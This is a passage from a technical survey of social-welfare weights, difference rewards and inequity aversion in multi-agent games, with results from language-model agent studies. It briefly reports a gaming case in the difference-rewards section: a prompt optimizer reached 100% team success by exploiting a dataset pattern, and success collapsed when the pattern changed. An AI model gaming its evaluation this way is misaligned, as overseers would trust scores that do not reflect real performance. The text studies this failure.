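In the earlier example with five agents, 10 units each and $c = 2$, a lone free-rider's payoff rises from 20 to 26 and total welfare falls from 100 to 90. The appeal factor is 6/10, so $\alpha = 0.6$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.375$ and $\lambda = 0.75$. In this game, a larger group makes the dilemma harder because each contributor gets back a smaller share of the same return.

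Unlike the price of anarchy, the selfishness level doesn't change when a designer adds a constant to every payoff. For example, adding a constant to the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma produced the two-agent public goods game in the first section, which has a selfishness level of $(1/3)/(1/3) = 1$, the same as the original. The selfishness level is therefore the safer measure for scoring rules with an arbitrary zero.

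The level also doesn't depend on how bad selfish play is. Suppose two agents get 1 each by cooperating, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while its partner gets 0. The level is 1 whether mutual defection pays each of them 0.9, a small loss, or 0.001, a near-total one, because the level depends only on the incentive to leave the optimum.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including a common version of the tragedy of the commons. Each agent takes a fraction $s_i$ of a resource and gets $s_i$ times the fraction left over. Welfare is highest when the agents together take half. If two agents take 0.25 each and one raises its take to 0.26, it gains 0.0024 and lowers welfare by only 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. If it raises its take to only 0.251, the appeal factor is 249. For small increases, the private gain is roughly proportional to the increase and the welfare loss is proportional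 to its square, so the appeal factor has no upper limit.

An infinite level means that no finite $\alpha$ reaches the exact optimum, but the agents in this game can get very close to it. When selfish, the two agents settle on taking 2/3 of the resource between them and reach 89% of the highest possible welfare. With $\alpha = 1$ they take 57% of the resource and reach 98%, and with $\alpha = 10$ they come within a tenth of a percent of the optimum, a gap too small to notice in a real system.

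A selfishness level of zero can mislead in the opposite direction. The Battle of the Sexes has a level of zero because every pure equilibrium is a social optimum, yet the pairs of models in *GT-HARMBENCH* failed to reach one more often than not. A level of zero means only that at least one equilibrium is socially optimal, and agents may still miss it or end up in a worse one.

### Do models act on the payoffs they are given?

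Mumcu and Yilmaz turn the λ form into a procedure. The agent lists a few candidate actions, gives each a private score and a group score, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum, where the private score has weight $1-\lambda$ and the group score has weight $\lambda$. When agents share a resource, the private score is the agent's demand divided by the largest demand allowed. The group score is welfare predicted from the other agents' recent demands, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores differ from the quantities in the formula because the private score leaves out the agent's own share of the congestion penalty and the two scores have different scales. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 in the procedure therefore need not match a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in the theory.

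*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides a stricter test by varying an agent's share of the team's reward. The agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or incur a query cost to discover a hidden hazard in another agent's case and warn that agent. A scripted partner ensures that the team succeeds if the agent queries and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 in total, so querying gives the agent a higher payoff when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the query cost. At a query cost of 0.10, the agent needs more than 45% of the team's reward. Below that share, querying is still better for the group.

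Three models switched between querying and not querying close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried when it stood to lose 0.05 and always did when it stood to gain 0.05. Two other models did not switch. One of them, Fable 5, queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying gave it a net loss, although it ranked the payoffs correctly every time it was asked. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first, in effect adding a social weight of its own.

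That weight was not stable. When both agents chose freely and had to complete the whole sequence of query, warning and decision, Fable 5 queried 55.6% of the time when querying had no cost and 5.6% when the cost was 0.15. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes this kind of change with a formula based on patterns in the models' written reasoning. In the formula, the weight on total welfare is the product of three factors. The first drops when the agent doesn't know how many players there are, the second is the fraction of rounds remaining, and the third is a penalty that pushes the weight close to zero after an opponent stops cooperating. If a designer adds a fixed weight, the agent's total weight on welfare will therefore still vary.

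Researchers use a task called Social Value Orientation, in which a person divides resources between themselves and someone else, to measure a similar weight in people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies it to models in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns and either may stop and take the larger part of a growing sum. In that title, alignment means behaving like human players, who cooperate more if they score higher on the task. For a six-step version of the game, Apt and Schäfer calculate a selfishness level of 1, because the last player gains 1 by stopping but reduces the pair's total by 1.

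### Difference rewards

If each agent's payoff is $W$, most of what moves the payoff is other agents' behavior. A *difference reward* removes that part. It is welfare minus what welfare would have been without the agent's action:

$$D_i(s) = W(s) - W(\varnothing_i, s_{-i})$$

Here $\varnothing_i$ is a default action, such as not taking part. Rahn and Schäfer write the same payoff in terms of costs and call the resulting games *social contribution games*.

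$D_i$ gives the agent the same incentives as $W$, because the subtracted term depends only on what the others do and so is the same for every action the agent could choose. A change of action that raises $W$ by 5 also raises $D_i$ by 5. The equilibria are therefore those of the common-interest game in which everyone maximizes $W$. Adding a social weight doesn't change the agent's incentives, because $D_i$ already reflects the full effect of its choice on the group.

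An agent can learn more easily from the difference reward than from $W$. In the public goods game with five agents and $c = 2$, if the default is to contribute nothing, the difference reward equals the agent's own contribution. An agent that contributes all 10 units always gets a difference reward of 10, while $W$ ranges from 60 to 100 depending on what the others contribute. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning were using difference rewards for this reason around 2000, with much simpler agents.

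The drawback is that someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise, which for language models can mean running the episode again. Malenfant's CREDIT, a method for improving agents' prompts, replays episodes with and without the query and gives credit for the difference, minus a penalty for the query. Malenfant developed it because rewarding the outcome alone had failed. A standard prompt optimizer raised the team success of Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100% while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimized prompt relied on a pattern in which the hidden hazard was always the option that looked best. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success dropped to 12.5% and then to 0%.

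CREDIT kept the agents querying, but the subtraction alone probably doesn't explain this, because a difference reward and $W$ favor the same actions. CREDIT also trains on pairs of cases that look the same but have different hidden hazards, so no guess based on appearance can be right for both.

### Inequity aversion

A social weight on $W$ is indifferent to who gets what. *Inequity aversion* instead penalizes gaps between payoffs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, include it in a model they fit to the choices of GPT-4o, drawing on work by the economists Fehr and Schmidt from 1999. For two agents, the payoff is

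$$p_i - e\max(0,\, p_j - p_i) - g\max(0,\, p_i - p_j)$$

where $e$ is the weight on envy, felt when the other agent has more, and $g$ the weight on guilt, felt when the other agent has less.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an inequity-averse agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 and its partner gets 0, so its adjusted payoff is $3 - 3g$, where $g$ is the weight it puts on being ahead. Cooperating yields 2, which is at least as good if $g$ is at least 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields $-3e$, where $e$ is the weight it puts on being behind, and defecting yields 1, so it defects. If $g$ is at least 1/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt. An inequity-averse agent is harder to exploit than one with a high social weight, but two of them can get stuck in mutual defection.

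GPT-4o's choices fit this pattern better than they fit concern for total welfare. In one of Lu and colleagues' games, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, mutual defection gives each 15, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. The second player sees the first player's move. If the first player cooperates, defecting gives the second player 45 more and raises the total from 90 to 100, so an agent with payoff $p + \alpha W$ defects at every $\alpha$. If the first player defects, cooperating lowers the second player's payoff by 5 and raises the first player's by 75, so even a small positive $\alpha$ favors cooperating. GPT-4o did the reverse, cooperating 90% of the time after cooperation and 2% after defection. Its estimated guilt weight of 0.61 is enough to explain this, since the threshold in this game is $45/80$, or about 0.56. People's estimated guilt weight was 0.24.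 Their estimated envy weight was 0.16, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o.

Envy can also reduce total welfare. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers 15 and keeps 85, and rejection leaves each player with 10, an otherwise selfish responder will reject the offer when its envy weight is above 1/14. This cuts the total payoff from 100 to 20. Reinforcement-learning researchers had tried inequity aversion on social dilemmas by 2018, before language models were commonly used as agents.

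### What if everyone did the same?

The *homo moralis* payoff, which Lu and colleagues take from the economists Alger and Weibull, contains no term for anyone else's welfare. The agent considers what it would get if the other agent acted as it does. If the agent chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$, its payoff is

$$(1-\kappa)\,p(x,y) + \kappa\,p(x,x)$$

The weight $\kappa$ runs from 0, for a selfish agent, towards 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, but each agent gets 1 less when both defect than when both cooperate. The agent cooperates if $\kappa$ is at least 1/2. The required $\gamma$ is also 1/2, and in the public goods example both thresholds are 0.375.

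Social weights and *homo moralis* preferences can lead to different choices in coordination games. Suppose two agents both use an old file format. Each gets 1 if they match on the old format, 2 if they match on a new one, and 0 if they mismatch. No social weight can make either agent switch alone, because both would then get 0. A *homo moralis* agent values switching at $2\kappa$, because it puts weight $\kappa$ on the payoff of 2 it would get if both switched, and it values staying at 1. It switches if $\kappa$ is above 1/2, and if both agents reason this way, they reach the better format.

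The same reasoning is harmful when agents should do different things. Suppose two agents each pick one of two jobs. Each gets 1 if they pick different jobs and 0 otherwise. If everyone picked the same job, everyone would get 0, so the best rule for everyone to follow is to flip a coin. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, an agent that knows its partner has taken the first job will still pick that job almost half the time.

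Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of the Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, solved for an agent with $\kappa = 0.5$ and no envy or guilt. The $\kappa$ estimated from the model's choices rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target, but its guilt weight fell only from 0.61 to 0.44, well above the target of zero. Without fine-tuning, the model still cooperated at a high rate that changed little with the payoffs, even when the system prompt described the same preference.

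## How large must the social weight be?

*Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz) derives an exact formula for the required social weight, λ, in a simple game where agents share a resource that works well up to a fixed capacity and gets congested beyond it. With five agents and mild congestion, λ must be at least 0.85. The number is this high mainly because the formula averages welfare over the group, so it does not mean that agents must be almost selfless. The threshold is sharp only because congestion starts abruptly. Where harm builds up gradually, each increase in λ helps a little and there is no threshold.

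### A resource with a hard limit

Suppose $n$ agents share a resource with capacity $C$, such as a rate limit. Each agent $i$ picks a demand $x_i$ between 0 and $x_{max}$, and $X$ is the total. The private payoff is

$$p_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\, X - C)$$

Each unit of use above capacity causes a loss of $\beta$, the congestion severity, which the agents share equally. Social welfare is therefore $W = X - \beta\max(0, X-C)$. Each extra unit raises welfare by 1 up to capacity and changes it by $1-\beta$ beyond capacity, so if $\beta > 1$, welfare is highest when total use is exactly $C$.

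During an overload, a selfish agent loses only $\beta/n$ for each extra unit it requests. If $\beta < n$, it still gains by asking for more, and the game is a social dilemma. With five agents, a capacity of 20 and $\beta = 1.6$, each agent gets 4 if each asks for 4. If one then asks for 5, the overload reduces everyone's payoff by 0.32, so that agent gets 4.68 and the others get 3.68. Total welfare drops from 20 to 19.4. If all five ask for 8, each gets 1.6.

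Now give each agent the payoff $(1-\lambda)p_i + \lambda W/n$. When the group is over capacity, one more unit changes the agent's private payoff by $1 - \beta/n$ and average welfare by $(1-\beta)/n$. The agent has no reason to ask for it if

$$(1-\lambda)\left(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\right) + \lambda\,\frac{1-\beta}{n} \le 0$$

Multiplying by $n$ and collecting terms leaves $n - \beta - (n-1)\lambda \le 0$, which gives the threshold

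$$\lambda^* = \frac{n-\beta}{n-1}$$

For five agents, the threshold social weight is 0.85 when $\beta = 1.6$ and 0.5 when $\beta = 3$. If the weight is below the threshold, every agent asks for the maximum whatever the others do, but above it no agent gains by adding to an overload.

### Why the threshold approaches 1 in large groups

During an overload, an agent that holds back one unit gives up 1 and saves the group $\beta$, of which everyone receives an equal part. This is the public goods game with $\beta$ in place of the factor by which the pot grows. Converting $\lambda^*$ to the form $p + \alpha W$ confirms this. Since $1 - \lambda^* = (\beta-1)/(n-1)$,

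$$\alpha^* = \frac{\lambda^*}{n(1-\lambda^*)} = \frac{n-\beta}{n(\beta-1)} = \frac{1-\beta/n}{\beta-1}$$

which is the selfishness level that Apt and Schäfer calculated for the public goods game in 2011. Mumcu and Yilmaz's threshold is therefore an older result in a different notation, applied to congestion.

The notation matters when the group grows. If an agent's own payoff has weight 1, the weight on each other agent's payoff is $\gamma^* = (n-\beta)/(\beta(n-1))$. The table compares the two notations for $\beta = 1.6$. The last column gives the share of its private payoff that an agent keeps if the group implements the weight as a pool with equal payouts.

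| Agents | $\lambda^*$ | $\gamma^*$ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.62 | 1.6% |
| No limit | 1 | 0.625 | 0% |

As the group grows, $\lambda^*$ tends to 1 but $\gamma^*$ tends only to $1/\beta$. In a very large group, an agent bears almost none of the congestion it causes, so it gains 1 from an extra unit while the others lose $\beta$ in total. The gain and loss balance when the agent gives each of the others' payoffs $1/\beta$ times the weight of its own. An agent in a group of a thousand therefore has to give each of the others only slightly more weight than an agent in a group of ten does.

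The apparent demand for near-total selflessness is an artifact of averaging if the weight exists only in a scoring rule. It is real if the pool moves real credits, because each of the 100 agents would keep 1.6% of what it earned and get the rest of its income from the average. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, measure dilemmas by the share each agent keeps, which is $\beta/n$ here, and warn that in some large groups agents would have to give away almost all their rewards.

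Agents that follow a verbal instruction have no explicit λ, but group size still matters. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compares strategies from models prompted to serve the collective with strategies from models prompted to be selfish. In a common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of the two prompts. In groups of 64, they reached only 50% of the possible welfare even when every strategy came from the collective prompt. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size.

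### Any division of the capacity is stable

Above the threshold, the agents use exactly $C$ in total, provided their combined requests could exceed it. The theory does not determine how they divide it, because once the total is $C$, no agent gains by changing its request, whatever its current share. An agent that asks for more causes an overload and lowers its socially weighted payoff. An agent that asks for less loses $1 - \lambda + \lambda/n$ per unit, which is always positive.

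With a capacity of 20, five demands of 4 are therefore an equilibrium, and so are demands of 8, 8, 4, 0 and 0 if the rules allow a demand of 8. An agent that demands 0 has no incentive to take a unit because, after weighting, the group's loss would exceed the agent's gain. All these outcomes have a welfare of 20, so the price of anarchy is 1 and the sum of payoffs can't rank them. Judging whether an unequal division is acceptable requires a different measure of welfare.

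The agents also have to coordinate on one of these divisions. If each of the five expects the others to use 10 in total, each asks for 10 and the group overshoots by 30, although none of them prefers an overload.

### What the simulation tested

For each demand $a$ that a language model proposes, Mumcu and Yilmaz's rule for choosing actions, introduced in the previous section, combines a private score, with weight $1-\lambda$, and a group score, with weight $\lambda$. The private score is $a/x_{max}$. For the group score, the agent predicts a total demand of $a + (n-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is its running estimate of average demand. It then divides the welfare of that total by a reference value such as $C$ and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

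The experiments tested five small language models, in groups of five with a capacity of 20, for 20 steps per episode. At $\beta = 1.6$, overload became rare only at high λ and fell most sharply near λ = 0.85. For some models, overload declined over a range of intermediate weights, while for others it stayed close to its maximum until just before the threshold. A further test of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct used $\beta = 3$. The group was overloaded throughout when λ was below 0.5 and never when λ was 0.5 or higher.

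These results show less about language models than they seem to, because a formula, rather than the models, determines what is good for the group. The models affect the outcome only through the candidate demands they propose, so a random number generator that proposed a wide enough range of demands would produce much the same curve. Mumcu and Yilmaz also attribute the differences between models to the candidates each one proposes.

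The rule also has a threshold of its own, which need not equal $\lambda^*$. Above capacity, one more unit raises the private score by $1/x_{max}$ and, with $C$ as the reference value, lowers the group score by $(\beta-1)/C$. The agent stops asking for more when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{C}{C + x_{max}(\beta-1)}$$

This equals $\lambda^*$ only if $x_{max} = C/(n-\beta)$, which is 5.9 at $\beta = 1.6$ and 10 at $\beta = 3$, so no single value fits both. The rule's thresholds at these two values of $\beta$ are 0.77 and 0.5 if the maximum demand is 10, and 0.85 and 0.63 if it is 6. Mumcu and Yilmaz give no value for $x_{max}$, so we can't tell how close the observed transitions should have been to 0.85 and 0.5.

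Changing the number of agents would distinguish the theorem from the rule. With capacity and maximum demand fixed, going from five agents to ten raises the theorem's threshold, $\lambda^*$, from 0.85 to 0.93 but leaves the rule's threshold unchanged, because the theorem divides welfare by the number of agents and the rule divides it by capacity. Changing $\beta$ would not distinguish them, because a higher $\beta$ lowers both thresholds.

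Cutting the group score off at zero creates a further problem. At $\beta = 3$ and a capacity of 20, welfare falls to zero when total demand reaches 30. If an agent expects the other four to ask for 7.5 or more each, every candidate demand, even zero, has a group score of zero. The agent then picks the largest demand at any λ below 1. If all five do this, they confirm each other's forecasts and the overload continues. The simulated groups at $\beta = 3$ evidently did not start from such forecasts, but a deployed group might, for example after a burst of retries. Letting the group score go below zero would remove this problem.

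For comparison, Malenfant had models choose their own demands in a common-pool game and optimized their prompts for a measure of social welfare. Qwen3-4B never used the capacity efficiently with its original prompt. It did so 64% of the time with a prompt from a standard optimizer and 72% with one from CREDIT, though the CREDIT figure varied widely between runs. Its welfare rose from 67% of the maximum to 92% with the standard optimizer and 88% with CREDIT. For a second model, efficient use rose from 2% to 24% and 29%, respectively. Optimizing prompts for the group's welfare thus brought large gains for one model and small or no gains for the other, and neither made a clean transition to full efficiency.

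### When harm builds up gradually

The threshold is sharp because the payoff has a kink at capacity $C$, where the harm from one more unit jumps from zero to $\beta$. The ratio of the agent's gain to the group's loss is the same for any overload, so a weight that prevents a large overload also prevents a small one.

The tragedy of the commons from the previous section has no kink. Each agent takes a fraction $x_i$ of a resource and gets $x_i(1-X)$, so welfare is $X(1-X)$ and the optimum is $X = 0.5$. With social weight λ, an agent stops taking more when

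$$(1-\lambda)(1 - X - x_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1-2X}{n} = 0$$

If λ is below 1, this condition is the same for every agent only if they all take the same amount. Substituting $x_i = X/n$ gives the total

$$X = \frac{n-(n-1)\lambda}{n+1-(n-1)\lambda}$$

For five agents, the results are:

| $\lambda$ | Total use | Welfare, % of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | 95 |
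| 0.95 | 0.55 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 |

Total use falls gradually as λ increases and reaches the optimum only at λ = 1. This again corresponds to an infinite selfishness level, because the equivalent $\alpha$ grows without limit as λ approaches 1. However, at λ = 0.85 the group loses only 5% of the possible welfare.

Without the kink, the only equilibrium for any λ below 1 is an equal split, because an agent that already takes a lot has less to gain from taking more. Of the two games, only the kinked one gives an exact total, but it leaves the division open.

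The outcome of both games depends on $m = n-(n-1)\lambda$. In the smooth game, the agents' total use is $m/(m+1)$, the same as that of $m$ selfish agents. In the congestion game, the threshold is $m = \beta$, where $m$ selfish agents would also stop overloading the resource. Five agents with $\lambda = 0.85$ therefore behave like 1.6 selfish agents. If the group grows to 100 with $\lambda$ still at 0.85, they behave like almost 16, and welfare in the smooth game falls to 22% of the optimum. If the designer instead keeps $\gamma$ at its five-agent value of 0.53, the 100 agents behave like 1.9 selfish agents, and welfare is 91% of the optimum.

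Most real tasks have neither payoff formula, but researchers can estimate the required weight by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) with seven reinforcement-learning agents, which were small neural networks, not language models. They first trained each agent on its own rewards, then increased the share of rewards that agents gave one another until the group's total reward stopped improving.

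In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples, and a patch never regrows once an agent takes its last apple. The total reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when it kept 29%. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, and growth slows as pollution rises. The total there rose more evenly, from 3,646 at 33% to 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%. This difference is expected if a point of no return acts like a kink, but five training runs per setting are too few to establish this.

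In the terms used above, each agent had to give another's reward between 1/3 and 2/5 of the weight it gave its own in Commons Harvest (λ ≈ 0.78–0.82), and between 2/5 and 1/2 in Clean Up (λ ≈ 0.82–0.88). These estimates are for agents that had already learned to be selfish. Agents that had only trained alone learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. Sharing did not help in a third game, which looked like a public goods problem. Willis and colleagues found that cooperating there was generally in each agent's own interest, and that the agents had already learned to do so while training in gradually growing groups. Agents that trained without this gradual growth did not learn to cooperate.

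Of the applications that Mumcu and Yilmaz propose, a limit on API requests comes closest to having a kink. Merge conflicts in a shared code repository probably increase gradually with the number of simultaneous edits, so a designer would do better to ask how much welfare each increase in the weight brings than to look for a critical value.

### Uncertainty about what others will do

The theorem assumes that an agent knows whether the group is over capacity. Usually it has to guess. Let $P$ be the probability, as the agent sees it, that one more unit will fall above capacity. Repeating the derivation with an expected loss of $\beta P$ in place of $\beta$ shows that the agent keeps asking for more until

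$$P = \frac{m}{\beta} = \frac{n-(n-1)\lambda}{\beta}$$

For five agents and $\beta = 1.6$, this probability is 1 at λ = 0.85 and 0.625 at λ = 1. An agent at the threshold is therefore only just unwilling to join an overload it considers certain, and even a completely selfless agent accepts an overload more than half the time.

Suppose the others' total demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 12 to 20, with a capacity of 20. An agent at the threshold demands 8, which makes an overload almost certain. A selfless agent demands 5. Between these two values of λ, the agent's demand falls smoothly from 8 to 5, so uncertainty removes the sharp transition even though the payoff still has a kink.

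The selfless agent is right to risk overload, because each unused unit of capacity lowers the group's welfare by 1, while each unit above capacity lowers it by only 0.6 after counting the benefit of that unit. The frequency of overload, Mumcu and Yilmaz's main measure, is therefore a poor guide to welfare. They suggest cautious estimates for noisy conditions, and their rule has an optional safety margin that treats capacity as smaller than it is. Caution makes sense when congestion is severe. A selfless agent would accept only a 10% chance of overload at $\beta = 10$, but that limit would waste capacity at $\beta = 1.6$.

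Delay can do more damage than noise, because all the agents react to the same old information. Suppose each agent sees the average demand after every step, moves its estimate a fraction $q$ of the way towards it, and asks for exactly the capacity it expects the others to leave. If the estimate is too low by 1, each of the five agents asks for 4 too much. After the update, the error is $1 - 5q$ times its previous size, or $1 - nq$ times in a group of $n$. With $q = 0.3$, the error halves and changes sign at each step, so demand settles. With $q = 0.5$, the error also changes sign but grows by half at each step, so the group swings more and more widely between overload and idleness until demand reaches its limits.

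The estimate converges only if $q$ is below $2/n$, which is 0.4 for five agents and 0.02 for a hundred. A large group of identical agents must therefore update slowly, so it will react late when demand really changes. A larger λ does not help, since the agents' objectives already favor staying within capacity. Staggering their updates would help, for the same reason that staggered starts would have helped the coding agents on a shared account.

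### Agents that differ

The formula also assumes identical agents. Mumcu and Yilmaz expect the single threshold to become a surface of combined weights when agents have different roles. They suggest giving more social responsibility to high-impact agents, such as those that can write to a database, and letting read-only agents be more selfish.

In the paper's own game, each agent's incentive under overload depends only on its own weight, so each agent has a separate minimum. Contrary to the suggestion, a smaller weight is enough to deter a more harmful action. Suppose one of the five agents loads the resource twice as heavily per unit of benefit to itself. At $\beta = 1.6$, an extra unit gives it a net gain of 0.36 and the other four a combined loss of 2.56, so it needs a $\gamma$ of only 0.14. An agent that loads the resource 0.7 times as heavily gains 0.776 while the others lose 0.896,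 so it needs 0.87. There may still be good reasons to give a high-impact agent more than its minimum, since errors in its estimates harm the group more.

Agents can also keep more of their own rewards by sharing only with those whose actions affect them. Willis and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a dilemma for three agents in a ring, in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises the next agent's by 3. If everyone shares equally with both of the others, each can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward without having an incentive to defect. If each shares only with the agent whose action affects it, each can keep 3/4. In both cases, an agent must count the reward of the agent it can help 1/3 as much as its own, and the targeted scheme lets agents keep more because it leaves out transfers that don't influence anyone's choice.

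Total welfare can stay the same even when some agents have no social weight. In the congestion game with a maximum demand of 10, one selfish agent takes 10 and the other four divide the remaining 10. But selfish agents can exploit the others. A second selfish agent leaves the others nothing, and a third causes an overload that they cannot prevent.

Groups of language models have done less well. *Social Priors* (2026) placed one model trained to be antisocial among four that could sustain a shared fish stock without it. None of these groups sustained the stock for the full 12 months. One likely reason is that overfishing reduces the fish available later, whereas an overload in the congestion game does no lasting damage. In the public goods game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the welfare of Claude and GPT groups had already fallen markedly when about 40% of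 the strategies had the collective prompt.

If some agents are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the designer must decide how many altruists the group needs. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) defines two minimum numbers: the fewest altruists that make some optimal outcome an equilibrium, and the fewest that make every equilibrium optimal. The second number may not exist. For games in which each agent picks one resource and delays rise linearly with use, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 with no altruists, 6/5 when half the agents are altruists and 1 when all are. On some road networks, however, a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers produces worse congestion than selfish drivers alone, as Hill and Brown (2024) note in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*.

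When agents' work differs in value, capacity can stay with the less valuable work even if every agent cares only about total welfare. Suppose agents whose work is worth 1 per unit hold all the capacity, and an agent whose work is worth 1.5 per unit has none. Moving one unit to that agent would raise welfare by 0.5, but only if one agent asks for less at the same moment as the other asks for more. At $\beta = 1.6$, the first change alone lowers welfare by 1 and the second alone lowers it by 0.1, so neither agent changes its request.

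## Can agents that all value the group's welfare still settle on a bad outcome?

Agents that care only about total welfare can still settle on a bad outcome, because each controls only its own action. If an improvement requires two agents to change their actions together, neither can achieve it alone. This happened in the earlier example, where capacity stayed with less valuable work. Full concern for the group makes the best outcome stable, but it can also leave worse outcomes stable, and in some games it stabilizes worse outcomes that were not stable before.

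### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Selfish agents in a stag hunt are in equilibrium when both hunt stag and also when both hunt hare. Now suppose each agent maximizes total welfare, which is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they differ. Hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone cuts the total from 6 to 3. This is true for any social weight, since the agent that switches loses 3 and its partner gains nothing. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 8/6, or 4/3, the same as for selfish agents.

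A social weight does change how confident an agent must be before it takes the risk. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner hunts stag and $\gamma$, as before, the weight on the partner's payoff. Hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare if

$$q \ge \frac{3}{4(1+\gamma)}$$

A selfish agent needs to be 75% sure that its partner will hunt stag, while a fully altruistic one needs to be only 37.5% sure, because it also counts the payoff of 4 that its partner would lose if left to hunt stag alone.

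Game theorists call the stag equilibrium *payoff-dominant* because both agents prefer it. The *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the safer one for an agent that doesn't know what its partner will do. Hare is risk-dominant for selfish agents, and stag becomes risk-dominant once $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. The difference may matter for groups that interact many times. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies how language models coordinate when their public information is corrupted, cites a 1993 result that persistent small shocks can select the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. A moderate social weight might therefore help a group leave the hare equilibrium eventually, though this can take a very long time.

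### How bad can the worst equilibrium be?

When every agent's payoff is total welfare, the social optimum is always an equilibrium, but so is every other outcome that no single agent can improve by changing only its own action. Chen and colleagues, building on results by Caragiannis and colleagues, calculate how bad these equilibria can be in several families of games. As before, $\gamma$ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that cares only about the total. Chen and colleagues write it as α, which means something else in Apt and Schäfer's formula. Most of these games are defined by costs rather than payoffs, so the price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost.

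| Family of games | Price of anarchy in the worst game | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion: agents choose sets of resources, and delays rise linearly with use | $(5+4\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$ | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cost sharing: the $n$ agents choose facilities, and users split each one's fixed cost | $n/(1-\gamma)$ | $n$ | no limit |
| Valid utility: choices have diminishing returns for the group, and each agent earns at least what it adds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
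| Single-resource congestion: each agent picks one resource from the same list | $4/(3+\gamma)$ | 1.33 | 1 |

Meanwhile, the best equilibrium improves. In linear congestion games, the bound on the price of stability is $2/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2 to 1 as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1. In cost-sharing games with ten agents, the bound falls from 2.9 to 1. The proofs use a function that mixes a selfish objective with total cost and has its minimum at an equilibrium. As $\gamma$ rises, this function approaches total cost, so its minimum approaches the social optimum.

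Altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse, because an agent that cares about others may stay in a bad outcome if leaving on its own would hurt them. Suppose ten agents split the cost of a service that costs 20, although one that costs 1 would do. Each pays 2. An agent that switches on its own pays only 1, so a selfish agent leaves. But the other nine must still cover the full 20, so the group's total cost rises to 21. At $\gamma = 1/2$, the agent's saving and the group's loss cancel, and all ten may stay, paying 20 times the optimum. At $\gamma = 1$, they may stay however much the service costs.

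Congestion can trap altruists in the same way. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three agents share three slow servers, with a delay of 2 per user, and three fast ones, with a delay of 1 per user. Each agent has a good plan, which uses one slow and one fast server, and a bad plan, which uses two slow and one fast. If all follow their good plans, no server has more than one user, and the total delay is 9. If all follow their bad plans, every slow server has two users, and the total is 27. An agent that alone switches back to its good plan cuts its own delay from 9 to 8 but raises the others' combined delay by 1, because they are still using the servers it moves to. A selfish agent switches anyway, which gives the second and then the third a reason to follow, and the total falls to 9. A fully altruistic agent has no reason to switch, because the total stays at 27. If the slow servers'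 delay is 1.9 per user instead of 2, it strictly prefers to stay with the bad plan.

The general proof, called a *smoothness argument*, adds up these individual decisions. Let $s$ be an equilibrium, $s^*$ the optimum, $C_i$ agent $i$'s cost, $C_{-i}$ everyone else's and $C$ the total. Agent $i$ does not gain by switching alone to its part of the optimum, so

$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) + \gamma\,[\,C_{-i}(s^*_i, s_{-i}) - C_{-i}(s)\,]$$

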